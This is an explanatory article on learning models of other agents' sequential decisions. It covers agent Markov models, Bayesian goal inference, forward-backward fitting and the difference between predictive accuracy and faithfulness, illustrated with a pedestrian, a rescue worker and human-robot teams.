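# Learning models of other agents' sequential decisions, and why accurate prediction does not make a model faithful

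## What it means to model another agent's decisions

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how one decision-maker can represent what another will probably do next and what in its surroundings or mind leads it to do so. Self-driving cars need such models of the people around them, and robots need models of the people they work with. The modelled decisions are usually sequential, meaning that each choice changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one.

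*Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a scenario called RoadWorld. A pedestrian is walking to one of two bus stops at opposite ends of a road, and a self-driving car watching her has to plan a path that keeps her safe without slowing down too much. The car is the observer, which learns the model, and the pedestrian is the agent, whose decisions the model describes. Her position is the visible state, since the car's sensors detect it at every moment. The stop she wants and the sidewalk she prefers make up the latent state, which affects where she steps but can't be detected by the sensors. Each step up, down, left or right is an action. Her policy is the probability of each action given both the visible and latent states. A trace is the record of her positions and actions during one walk.

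The goal is missing from the trace, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from that gap. Nobody has to be hiding anything for it to open. As Orlov-Savko and colleagues point out, even a cooperative person in full view acts on workload, beliefs and preferences that are hard to sense, and several of these may be at work at once and change during the task. (In RoadWorld they keep both preferences fixed for the length of a walk. A real pedestrian who sees her bus pull away may change her mind.)

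### Reasoning from steps to goals

An observer that cannot see an agent's goal can still work out how probable each goal is. To do this, it uses conditional probability, the probability of A given that B is the case, written P(A | B). A policy consists of conditional probabilities of the form P(step | position, goal).

Some invented numbers show the working. Suppose that 30% of the people who come this way want the right-hand stop and 70% the left-hand one. These figures are the car's prior, its probabilities before the pedestrian moves. Suppose also that someone bound for the right-hand stop steps right with probability 0.6, and that someone bound for the left-hand stop does so with probability 0.2, to get round a puddle, say. The pedestrian steps right. The likelihood of a goal is the probability that the observed step has under that goal, so 0.6 for the right-hand stop and 0.2 for the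 left-hand one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(right-hand stop | step right) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

This result, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next step. If the agent takes two more steps to the right, with the same policy at each position, the posterior rises to 0.79 and then to 0.92.

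The same rule compares whole models as well as goals. For two models M₁ and M₂,

P(M₁ | traces) / P(M₂ | traces) = [P(traces | M₁) / P(traces | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

If every possible trace has the same probability under both models, the likelihood ratio in the middle equals one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Even a thousand mornings of data from the car would provide no evidence about which model is right.

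### Predictive accuracy and faithfulness

Predictive accuracy is how well a model forecasts actions in situations like those it was fitted to. Researchers usually measure it by holding back part of the data and counting how many of the held-back choices the model predicts correctly. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) defines it this way and also defines model recovery. To test model recovery, experimenters generate data from a known model and fit several candidates to it. They then measure how often the candidate that predicts best is the one that generated the data, since this is not guaranteed.

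A model is faithful if its latent states, their changes over time and its policy match those that produce the agent's behaviour. The states' names don't have to match, so the car's software loses no information if it stores the two goals as "type 1" and "type 2". Unhelkar and Shah argued in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior* (2019) that prediction is only part of such a model's purpose, and that interaction with people also requires the model to match the process that generates their behaviour.

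Accuracy and faithfulness tend to go together. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski and colleagues (2026) studied people predicting what algorithms would do, and compared people's ideas of an algorithm's objective with its actual objective. Participants whose idea fully matched the objective predicted the algorithm's behaviour with 97.5% accuracy on average, and accuracy fell steadily as the match got worse. But 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the true objective. A high score is therefore some evidence that the observer has understood the agent, but it is weak evidence in any single case.

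### Three levels of agreement

A model can match an agent's actions in familiar conditions, its actions after conditions change, or the internal variables behind those actions. The pedestrian example shows that a model can match some of these without matching the others.

Suppose she walks right on every recorded morning because her bus leaves from the right-hand stop. She reads a departure board by her front door, chooses a stop, and keeps it in mind until she gets there. Shop awnings also line the right-hand half of the road, and the car's model includes a preference for shelter but no bus stops. On ordinary mornings, this model can give each of her steps the same probability as her actual decision process does, in which case no model could predict those mornings more accurately. One night the bus company moves her bus to the left-hand stop. The next morning she turns left, but the model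 still predicts a right turn, and the car plans its path based on that prediction.

Moving the bus is an intervention, a deliberate change to one cause of behaviour that leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example with the same structure. An AI system chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows exactly what each treatment does to patients in the setting where the system learned. The system then has to choose for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. The paper describes two internal models the system could have, both consistent with everything the observer has seen. Under the new condition, the system would choose the first treatment if it had one model and the second treatment if it had the other.

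A better model of the pedestrian might have her head, at every step, for whichever stop the departure board shows at that moment. This model passes the test that the awning model failed. When the company moves the bus overnight and the board changes, it correctly predicts that she will turn left. But its internal variables are still wrong, because it represents only the board and not the goal she has in mind. If the company changes the board after she has set off, the model predicts that she will turn round in the middle of the road, but she keeps walking to her original stop, which is now the wrong one.

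The choice of model also matters if the car can do more than avoid her. Suppose it could display a message that her bus has moved. The message would save her the walk, but the board model implies that it would be useless, because that model assumes she always acts on the latest information. Yet the board model had correctly predicted her steps on every ordinary morning and on the morning after the bus moved.

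A model that still matches an agent after one change may therefore fail after another. Which changes are likely to reveal a model's errors depends partly on how its builders set it up. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point about standard kinds of model, such as linear functions, decision trees and neural networks. These probably do not reflect how people reach decisions, and such a model may predict wrongly wherever it cannot express the computation a person carries out.

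In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) expects modelling mental states to help in rare situations, where a program that only extrapolates a pedestrian's path has few examples to go on. This is plausible, but he concedes that if the observer learns about minds only by watching behaviour, it is unclear how that knowledge makes up for behaviour it has never seen.

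### Why a teammate may need the reason

A car that passes a pedestrian once can manage with a forecast of her next few steps. Teammates depend on each other for longer, and they need what research on teams calls a shared mental model, an understanding of the task and of one another that the members hold in sufficiently similar form. *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2011) defines this formally, following earlier work by Jonker. The definition starts from a set of questions Q that the model must be able to answer. A group shares a model M to the extent θ, with respect to Q, if each member's mental model covers all the subjects in Q and agrees with M on the answers at least to the extent θ. For the car and the pedestrian, Q might include which stop she is heading for, who goes first at the crossing,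 and whether the car will brake if she steps off the kerb. If agreement means the share of matching answers, and the car and the pedestrian each match M on nine questions in ten, then θ is 0.9.

Limiting Q keeps the requirement reasonable. As Jonker and colleagues note, a firefighter at an accident does not need to know the details of the injuries the ambulance crew is treating.

The definition of a shared mental model does not require the model to be true. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) quotes the team researcher Nancy Cooke, who points out that team members can agree on every answer and "they could all be wrong". Some researchers therefore measure accuracy alongside similarity, while others leave accuracy out of the concept. Faithfulness differs from both similarity and accuracy. If the pedestrian wrongly believes that her bus leaves from the right-hand stop,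 a faithful model of her includes that false belief. A car that had the same false belief would agree with her but could not help her. It could correct her if it represented both where the bus actually leaves from and where she thinks it does.

*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes the model a person has of herself, the machine's model of the person, and the person's model of the machine. To be faithful, the machine's model of the person must match whatever produces her choices. This may differ from her model of herself, because people are often wrong about their own reasons.

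The simplest reason to model why an agent acts, and not just what it does, is that plans fail. Jonker and colleagues give the example of an American football team that shares the quarterback's plan and can still play well when someone fumbles the catch. If a move fails, a player who knows its purpose can look for another way to achieve it, which a player who had only predicted the move could not do. In *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk accordingly distinguish knowledge of intentions, meaning what teammates want and plan to do, from knowledge of the current situation. They describe a rule for keeping intentions shared, under which team members announce each action before they take it.

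The reason must also be the right one, and a convincing reason is easy to produce. "She likes to stay out of the rain" plausibly explains the pedestrian's choice, but it may not be her actual reason. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes this point about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which researchers now use to predict people's choices and write out reasons for them. Wang treats predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it as separate achievements that need separate evidence. A system that predicts choices well and gives a fluent rationale for each may not explain them at all.

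### What "true model" means

When we call a model of the pedestrian true, we make a claim about her at a chosen level of description. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrates this with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when a clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. A more detailed description would mention gears but not what they are made of. Each description can be right or wrong on its own terms, and none is the only true one. In the same way, "she is heading for the right-hand stop" is a claim about what organises her steps. We can make that claim without taking a view about her neurons, or about circuits if the agent is a machine. Bellot and colleagues likewise use the internal models in their proofs to represent how a system decides, and make no claim about its actual architecture. Wang adds that anyone who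 claims to explain a decision should name the level, because an account of what a person paid attention to differs from an account of what she wanted.

The philosophical position behind this usage is functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that something is a belief or a desire because of its role, meaning its causal relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour, regardless of what it is made of. An early version described a mind by a table listing, for each combination of internal state and input, the probability of every next state and output. If the input is the visible state and the output is the action, this table is very nearly a model of an agent with latent states. Later functionalists mostly gave up the table because each of its states is a state of the whole system at once, but they still defined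 mental states by their roles.

Dennett thought a description of this kind only has to match behaviour. In his view, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from beliefs and desires really has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to get right. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use even though nobody can find one by cutting an object open. Functionalists ask for slightly more, because they think a mental state is more than a disposition to behave. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, so a correct description also has to get the relations among her states right.

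The two views nearly agree in practice if "behaviour" includes what the agent would do in conditions nobody has recorded. The pedestrian's stored goal is real on either view, because it would keep her walking the wrong way after the board changed. A stricter realist such as Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs must ultimately be structures in the brain, can reply that an observer might match everything she would ever do and still be wrong about her. No trace and no intervention on the road could reveal such an error. Researchers who model agents therefore use "true model" in a more modest sense, to mean the latent states, their changes and the policy that generate the behaviour at the chosen level, whatever they are made of.

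## Choosing the form of the model

Before an observer can learn from traces, its builders have to decide which variables the model contains and what may influence what. The awning model of the pedestrian has no variable for bus stops, so the car could not learn that she is heading for one, no matter how many recorded mornings it had. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that its assumed form cannot represent how the agent decides, and more data will not fix this. Builders can also choose a form so flexible that the traces they have cannot determine its parameters.

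### The world, the mind and the policy

In a controlled Markov chain, the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a, so a table of probabilities Ts(s′ | s, a) describes how the chain moves. In RoadWorld, s is the pedestrian's square, and a step to the right takes her to the next square with certainty. Orlov-Savko and colleagues built another test world in which a rescue worker can send a drone to fetch a first-aid kit, and the drone succeeds only 80% of the time. What happens next doesn't depend on the route the worker took to her square. Where the past does matter, builders must include it in the state, so in the rescue world s also records which kits the worker has already collected.

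A controlled Markov chain gives the consequences of actions but not the reasons for choosing them. The agent Markov model (AMM), which Unhelkar and Shah introduced in 2019, adds a latent state and a policy. Its full specification is the tuple (S, X, A, Ts, Tx, bs, bx, π):

- S, X and A are the sets of visible states s, latent states x and actions a.
- bs(s) and bx(x) are the probabilities of the starting values.
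- Ts(s′ | s, a) and Tx(x′ | x, s, a) are the probabilities of the next visible state and the next latent state.
- π(a | s, x) is the policy.

The visible and latent parts together form one larger controlled Markov chain, whose transition splits into two factors:

Tf(s′, x′ | s, x, a) = Ts(s′ | s, a) × Tx(x′ | x, s, a)

The latent state x does not appear in Ts, so the pedestrian's goal of reaching the right-hand stop can affect the visible state only by changing the probabilities in π and therefore the action she takes. The visible state and her actions can change her goal directly, because Tx contains s and a. For example, if the visible state includes the buses, seeing one pull away can change her goal.

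Once the car knows which square she was on and which step she took, the square she lands on gives it no further information about her goal, so all the evidence about x comes from her choice of actions. The assumption that Ts does not depend on x is reasonable for goals and preferences but doubtful for fatigue, since a tired worker who tries to lift a kit may drop it. To model fatigue, builders would have to let Ts depend on x, or count a clumsy lift and a clean lift as different actions.

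### Several latent variables at once

The factorial agent Markov model (FAMM) replaces the single latent state with a list of variables, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₘ). In the rescue world, x₁ is urgency, which is on or off, and x₂ is fatigue, which is low, medium or high. A worker who feels urgency walks through radioactive squares that she would otherwise avoid, and fatigue makes all her choices more random.

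For a run of K + 1 decisions, numbered 0 to K, the model multiplies the probability of the starting values by the probability of every choice and every change:

P(states, latent states and actions) = bs(s₀) × bx(x₀) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, xₜ) × ∏ Ts(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × Tx(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The first product runs over all the decisions and the second over the K transitions between them. An AMM has the same formula with a single latent variable.

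A trace contains no latent states, so its probability is the sum of this expression over every sequence of latent states that could lie behind it. The pedestrian's first two steps give a small example. As before, she wants the right-hand stop with probability 0.3 at the start, and she steps right with probability 0.6 if she wants that stop and 0.2 if she wants the other. Suppose now that she also has a 10% chance of changing her mind between steps. Four sequences of goals could lie behind two steps to the right:

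- right, then right: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0972
- right, then left: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0036
- left, then right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0084
- left, then left: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0252

The trace has probability 0.1344 given her starting square. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the trace, so fitting algorithms compute the sum step by step instead of listing every sequence.

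### What the factors save

If a worker's urgency, fatigue and trust in the drone can each be low, medium or high, the three variables have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint values. For one visible state and one action, an unrestricted Tx has a probability for each of the 27 next values given each of the 27 current values. The probabilities for each current value add up to one, so only 26 of them are free, which makes 27 × 26 = 702 free probabilities in total. If each variable changes independently of the others, it has two free probabilities for each of its own three current values, and the total for the three variables is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

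The saving comes from assuming that the variables are independent, not from writing the latent state as a list. The FAMM's definition puts the whole list into Tx(x′ | x, s, a), which allows the variables to affect one another in any way. Intermediate assumptions are also possible. The count is 30 if tiredness affects how urgency changes but the variables are otherwise independent, and 162 if each variable's next value depends on all three current values but is drawn separately. Even the last model is misspecified if an event the observer cannot see, such as a phone call, raises the worker's urgency and destroys her trust at the same moment.

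The policy table stays the same size even if the latent variables change independently, because the worker may act differently under each combination of urgency, fatigue and trust. With six actions, the table needs 27 × 5 = 135 free probabilities for each visible state. In the version of the rescue world with the drone, Orlov-Savko and colleagues count 1,512 combinations of visible and latent state, each with six possible actions, which makes 7,560 free probabilities. They supplied Tx in advance and fitted only the policy, so their experiments don't test whether a smaller Tx is easier to learn.

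An AMM can represent any behaviour that a FAMM can. For the comparison on RoadWorld, the AMM used one latent state with four values in place of two preferences with two values each. A FAMM's separate variables are useful because people know things about each one. An expert may be able to say that fatigue builds up slowly, or read it from a heart monitor, without having any opinion about "latent state 14".

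### One latent state for each team member

*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) extends the AMM to teams. In its running example, Alice and a robot called Rob carry boxes to a flag. Each box is so heavy that both must lift it and walk in the same direction. Alice and Rob each have a latent state, which is the place they plan to go next. If Alice heads for the box at the top left while Rob heads for the one at the bottom left, neither box moves.

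Each member i has a separate starting distribution, policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s, xᵢ) and latent transition Txᵢ(xᵢ′ | xᵢ, s, a, s′), where a is the whole team's joint action and s′ is the resulting visible state. Rob's goal can therefore change because of what Alice just did, but not directly because of what she is thinking. This extends the single-agent assumption to two agents. Alice cannot tell Rob her plan in such a model unless the actions include speech, and in the 2022 model they do not.

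The example also shows how quickly tables grow. The boxes stand on a seven-by-seven grid, yet the task has 38,988 visible states. With five possible targets and six actions, a complete policy table for one member has almost a million free probabilities. When Seo and Unhelkar recorded people doing the task, they collected 66 traces with an average of 68 steps, or about 4,500 decisions by the human partner, so most of the table would have no observations. Reasoning about the team is harder still, because two members with five targets each have 25 joint latent states and four members have 625.

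*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks, which can generalize from one state to similar ones. It also drops the assumption that every team member sees everything. Each member acts on a private observation oᵢ, choosing a subtask with probability ζᵢ(xᵢ | oᵢ, previous xᵢ) and then an action with probability πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, xᵢ). The builders must still list the possible subtasks beforehand. If Alice sometimes pauses to rest and resting is not on the list, the model can only assign her pauses to another subtask.

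### Copying actions, with or without a style

Behavioural cloning trains a program to reproduce the recorded action from the recorded state. It learns π(a | s) and has no latent state. This is enough if the visible state contains everything the agent acts on. But in the pedestrian example, where people heading for the two stops step right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, cloning predicts 0.32 for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. It gives the same forecast for a woman who has just walked ten squares to the right as for a man arriving from the other side.

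A cloning network with a memory of earlier steps can avoid this mistake, because a person's recent path is evidence of her goal. But that memory is a list of numbers, with no labels showing which of them, if any, represent the goal.

*InfoGAIL* (2017) models people who behave in different styles by giving the policy an extra input, a latent code c, so that it becomes π(a | s, c). The network might otherwise learn to ignore c, so the method also rewards it for high mutual information between the code and the trace, which means that someone who saw the trace could guess the code. The method discovers the styles by itself, but it assumes that each trace has one style from beginning to end. It also attaches no meaning to the codes, so a person has to look at what the policy does under each code and name it.

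*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) still uses the idea of a fixed style. Its latent variable z covers a partner's style, skill and reaction speed, and the paper represents a human population as a probability distribution over z. For a given z, planning is simpler because the machine can average over the partner's likely actions and treat the partner as part of the environment's dynamics.

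People who change during a task require a more flexible model. *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (2023) lets the human's latent state vary and notes that it may not be Markovian, meaning that its next value may depend on more than its current one. For instance, a worker's trust in a drone might depend on how many times the drone has failed this week. The method therefore learns a summary of the recent interaction that can serve as a Markovian latent state. An AMM can account for the past failures only if its builders think to include the failure count in x or s.

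### Programs and known types

Many routines look more like a small program than a weighing of probabilities. A finite-state controller has a few internal states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for acting in each. Video game designers use such controllers for guards, who patrol until they see an intruder and then give chase. The controller is close to an AMM whose latent state changes by fixed rules instead of probabilities.

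*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write these controllers. Its system, ROTE, shows the language model a short trace and asks for many different Python programs that could have produced it. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit the trace, allowing for some noise. If the system assumes 10% noise and there are six actions, the action a program predicts has probability 0.9 and each of the other five has 0.02. A single wrong prediction therefore makes a program 45 times less probable relative to one that got the step right. The forecast is a weighted vote of the best programs.

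ROTE needs little data about the agent. Jha and colleagues had people act out ten scripts in a grid world with coloured blocks, then asked 25 other people to watch 20 steps and guess what came next. ROTE predicted the next action about as well as the human guessers. It did better than they did on mechanical routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but worse on scripts with a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. Looser code also fit the human traces better than programs with a strict state-machine structure, which suggests that people improvise even when following a script.

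The researchers behind ROTE designed it only to predict actions and scored it only on those predictions. They suggest that its programs count as beliefs if a belief is just a disposition to act, but they leave open whether the programs resemble the way people reason about minds. A short program that reproduces the pedestrian's walk might contain a variable for her bus stop, or it might be a rule for following awnings.

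Type-based models start instead from a list of complete policies, such as a cautious partner and a hasty one. The observer only has to infer which type its partner is, using the same calculation the car used for two goals, and a few steps may be enough. But the probabilities of the listed types always add up to one, so the observer will still match a partner who fits none of them to the types on the list.

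In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) build the list automatically for Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. They train a varied pool of artificial partners and sort them into clusters. Two pairs of players count as similar if they still score well after swapping partners. If each pair earns 100 points before the swap and each mixed pair earns 90, the similarity is 180/200, or 0.9. They then train one specialist to work with each cluster, and during play the system picks the specialist that suits the new partner.

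That measure groups partners by how well they cooperate rather than by how they decide. A player who fetches onions because the pot is empty and one who always fetches onions first could be in the same cluster. This may be harmless when choosing a good response in the kitchen, as long as the pot is empty at the start.

### Deriving the policy from goals

A policy table treats what the agent does in each state as a separate fact to be learned. A reward-based model calculates the policy from what the agent wants and believes, assuming that the agent acts more or less rationally. The advantage, according to Milch and Koller's *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013, first presented in 2000), is that an expert doesn't have to write down by hand how likely each action is in each circumstance, because decision theory can derive these probabilities from the agent's beliefs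 and preferences.

Inferring what an agent knows from its actions can also reveal facts about the world. In one example, an analyst sees a hostile state buy anthrax and wants to know whether a vaccine against it works. The state may have tested the vaccine when the analyst's own side has not, so the purchase is evidence about the result. A model that only copied actions could not support this inference, because it does not represent what the buyer knows.

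The rescue worker's behaviour can be described much more compactly by rewards than by a policy table. Orlov-Savko and colleagues generated it from the rule π ∝ exp(Q / fatigue), where Q is the total reward she can expect after an action, given how urgent the task feels to her. In the world without the drone, her policy table has 504 rows of four actions, or 1,512 free probabilities. The rule produces all of them from a few rewards and three levels of fatigue. If somebody moves the radioactive squares, an observer that knows the rule can work out her new policy, while an observer with only the table has to watch her again. Their FAMM still fits the table because it is designed to avoid assuming that people are rational. Inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers rewards from behaviour, requires an explicit assumption about how rational people are.

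The newest reward-based systems no longer need an expert to specify each model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model reads a description of the situation and writes the parameters of a rational agent. The agent's beliefs must be consistent with what it observes, and it must pursue its goals efficiently. The system leaves out whatever the situation makes unnecessary. For example, if the agent can see everything, the model has no separate variable for its beliefs, because they are assumed to match the facts. This is reasonable for an attentive agent, but it would wrongly treat a person who wasn't looking as if they knew the facts.

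### Networks trained on many minds

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) presents ToMnet, a network trained on many agents so that it can quickly model a new one. Its name comes from theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Its character net condenses traces from an agent's past episodes into a description of the agent's general habits. The mental net condenses the current episode so far into a second description, and the prediction net uses both to predict what the agent will do next. The network's weights come to encode what the training agents have in common, leaving an agent's description to capture how it differs from them.

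ToMnet has no built-in list of goals or rule of rationality. After training on artificial agents with a limited view of their surroundings, it still learned implicitly that these agents can hold false beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later variant, Trait-ToM, in which an agent's character adjusts the weights of the prediction network instead of entering it as a description. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet's three parts to teams, using a single network to predict several kinds of teammate from different observers' viewpoints.

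ToMnet's designers did not aim for faithfulness. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes them as holding that such a model "should make little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure", since people don't estimate the activity of each other's neurons either. That leaves open whether a model's description of an agent should contain anything that corresponds to a goal. Researchers still disagree about how realistic models should be. In their note to *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) ask whether cognitive models should reflect biological processes, or whether performance is enough if the system is reliable and people can interpret its mechanism.

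Training a network on labels can make its latent states understandable. The theory-of-mind network that Ni and colleagues use in Overcooked outputs the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. The game supplies the correct labels during training, but no such source exists for a human cook.

A general language model can also serve as the partner model without special training. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4o the recent history of an artificial agent and asked for its next action. Accuracy exceeded 75% for an agent driving a car out of a valley, where guessing among the three actions would score 33%, but it fell on harder tasks. Those models are now well out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. Longer histories sometimes made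 the forecasts worse, which is a more lasting concern. Extra history cannot make forecasts worse on average for an observer that applies Bayes' rule with a correct AMM, but an observer that asks a language model directly has no such guarantee. ROTE uses the language model only to propose programs and weighs the evidence with explicit probabilities.

### What decides the choice

The best form for the model depends mostly on how much data is available, whether the agent's mental states change as it acts, whether the agent is roughly rational, and whether a person has to understand the model's latent states.

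| Form | Data needed | Latent state can change during the task | Assumes rationality | Latent states mean something to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Much | Has none | No | Has none |
| InfoGAIL | Much | No | No | Only after someone interprets the codes |
| AMM and FAMM | Little, if experts supply structure and the task is small | Yes | No | Yes, if experts define or label them |
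| Finite-state programs | Little | Yes | No | The code is readable, but need not describe a mind |
| Known types | Little for a new partner, much to build the list | Only by switching type | Depends on the types | If the types have clear names |
| Reward-based models | Little | Yes, if the builders include it | Yes, at least roughly | Yes, as goals and beliefs |
| ToMnet and its successors | Much in training, little for a new agent | Yes | No | Not without labels |

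Data on people are usually scarce, and the forms that need little data get the rest of their information from another source. An AMM gets it from experts, a reward-based model from the assumption of rationality, a type-based model from earlier partners, and ROTE from the text used to train its language model. The choice of form should depend on which source the builder trusts for the person being modeled. For example, rationality is a poor assumption for someone exhausted at the end of a rescue shift, who may also be unlike any of the earlier partners.

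A model that wrongly assumes a fixed goal is slow to detect a change. Suppose the pedestrian takes ten steps to the right and then changes her mind. Under the probabilities used above, each step to the right triples the odds on the right-hand stop, and each step in any other direction halves them. A car that assumes a fixed goal needs 15 steps in other directions before it rates the left-hand stop as more likely. A car that allows a 10% chance of change at every step needs three. If she never changes her mind, the second car ends up slightly less confident than the first, because its probability for the right-hand stop levels off at about 0.95 however long she keeps going right.

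Whether the latent states need to be interpretable depends on what the observer uses them for. A car that predicts pedestrians' movements only to decide when to brake can use states with no clear interpretation. But Rob can't tell Alice that she seems to be heading for the wrong box unless some variable in his model represents the box she has in mind. Naming a variable "target" when building the model does not guarantee this, because the fitted variable may track some other regularity in her behaviour.

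## Fitting the model to observed behaviour

After the builders have chosen the model's variables, the observer has to estimate the model's probabilities from traces. Most of this work is estimating the policy, which is difficult because traces don't include the agent's latent states, such as its goals. If they did, the observer could count how often someone who wants the right-hand bus stop steps right from a certain square. If the observer already knew the policy, it could infer the goals with Bayes' rule, as the car did. But it knows neither, and it needs each one to estimate the other.

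The standard solution starts with a guessed policy. The observer uses it to calculate how probable each latent state was at each step, re-estimates the policy from those probabilities, and repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing.

### Inferring the goals from a guessed policy

We can do the first calculation by hand in a world smaller than RoadWorld. An agent stands on a line of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 2 and moves right, right and left, so it ends in cell 3. Its goal is one end of the line. Both ends are equally likely at first, and between moves the goal stays the same with probability 0.9. Under the observer's current guess at the policy, the agent moves towards its goal with probability 0.8, away from it with probability 0.1 and waits with probability 0.1.

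The forward message F(t, x) is the probability of the first t moves together with latent state x at move t. In this world the cells follow with certainty from the moves, so Ts drops out:

F(t, x) = π(aₜ | sₜ, x) × Σ F(t − 1, y) × Tx(x | y)

The sum is over the goals y the agent could have had at the previous move. At the first move, the prior of 0.5 replaces the sum.

- Move 1 (right). Goal left: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Goal right: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
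- Move 2 (right). Goal left: 0.1 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.0085. Goal right: 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.292.
- Move 3 (left). Goal left: 0.8 × (0.0085 × 0.9 + 0.292 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0295. Goal right: 0.1 × (0.0085 × 0.1 + 0.292 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0264.

The last two numbers add up to 0.0558, the probability of the whole trace under the guessed policy. Dividing 0.0295 by this total gives a probability of about 0.53 that the goal is now left. The single step to the left outweighs the two to the right because the agent may have changed its goal in between.

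Forward messages use only the past. To judge an earlier move with hindsight, the observer also needs the backward message B(t, x), the probability of all the later moves given latent state x at move t:

B(t, x) = Σ Tx(y | x) × π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, y) × B(t + 1, y)

Nothing follows the last move, so B is 1 there. At the second move, B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 if the goal was left, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 if it was right. Multiplying the two kinds of message gives 0.0085 × 0.73 ≈ 0.0062 for left and 0.292 × 0.17 ≈ 0.0496 for right. After the agent turns round, the probability that the goal was right at the second move therefore falls from 0.97 to about 0.89.

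| Move | F (left, right) | B (left, right) | P(goal right) at the time | P(goal right) looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right | 0.05, 0.4 | 0.0793, 0.1297 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2: right | 0.0085, 0.292 | 0.73, 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 3: left | 0.0295, 0.0264 | 1, 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The same messages give the probability of each pair of successive goals. There is a 42% chance that the agent switched goals from the right end to the left between the second and third moves, and a 47% chance that it wanted the right end both times and took one step the wrong way. Most of the remaining 11% is the chance that it wanted the left end both times.

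The most probable sequence of goals is right, right, right, with a probability of 46%, followed by right, right, left with 41%. The first sequence has the agent wanting the right end at the third move, although left is the more probable goal at that move when we sum the probabilities of all the sequences.

### Re-estimating the policy

The second calculation treats these probabilities as fractions of an observation. The agent's leftward step began in cell 4, and the goal was left with probability 0.53. The observer therefore adds 0.53 of a leftward step to the row of the policy table for cell 4 and goal left, and 0.47 of one to the row for cell 4 and goal right. Orlov-Savko and colleagues write the rule for the FAMM as

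λ(a | s, x) = ρ(a | s, x) + expected number of times the agent took action a in state s with latent state x

Here ρ is a prior count, which works like an imaginary observation made before the data. If nothing is known about the agent, the suggested value is 1/|A|, one divided by the number of actions, so that the prior for a whole row weighs as much as one real step. The counts λ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible policies for that row. Its mean is each count divided by the row's total.

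With prior counts of 1/3, the mean probability of moving left from cell 4 becomes (0.33 + 0.53) / 1.53 ≈ 0.56 if the goal is left and (0.33 + 0.47) / 1.47 ≈ 0.55 if it is right. The observer has learned almost nothing from this ambiguous step about how the two goals differ. The first move was clearer, and the probabilities of a rightward step in the two rows for cell 2 are now 0.65 and 0.38. If an expert had labelled the goals, all the counts would be whole numbers and one round would be enough.

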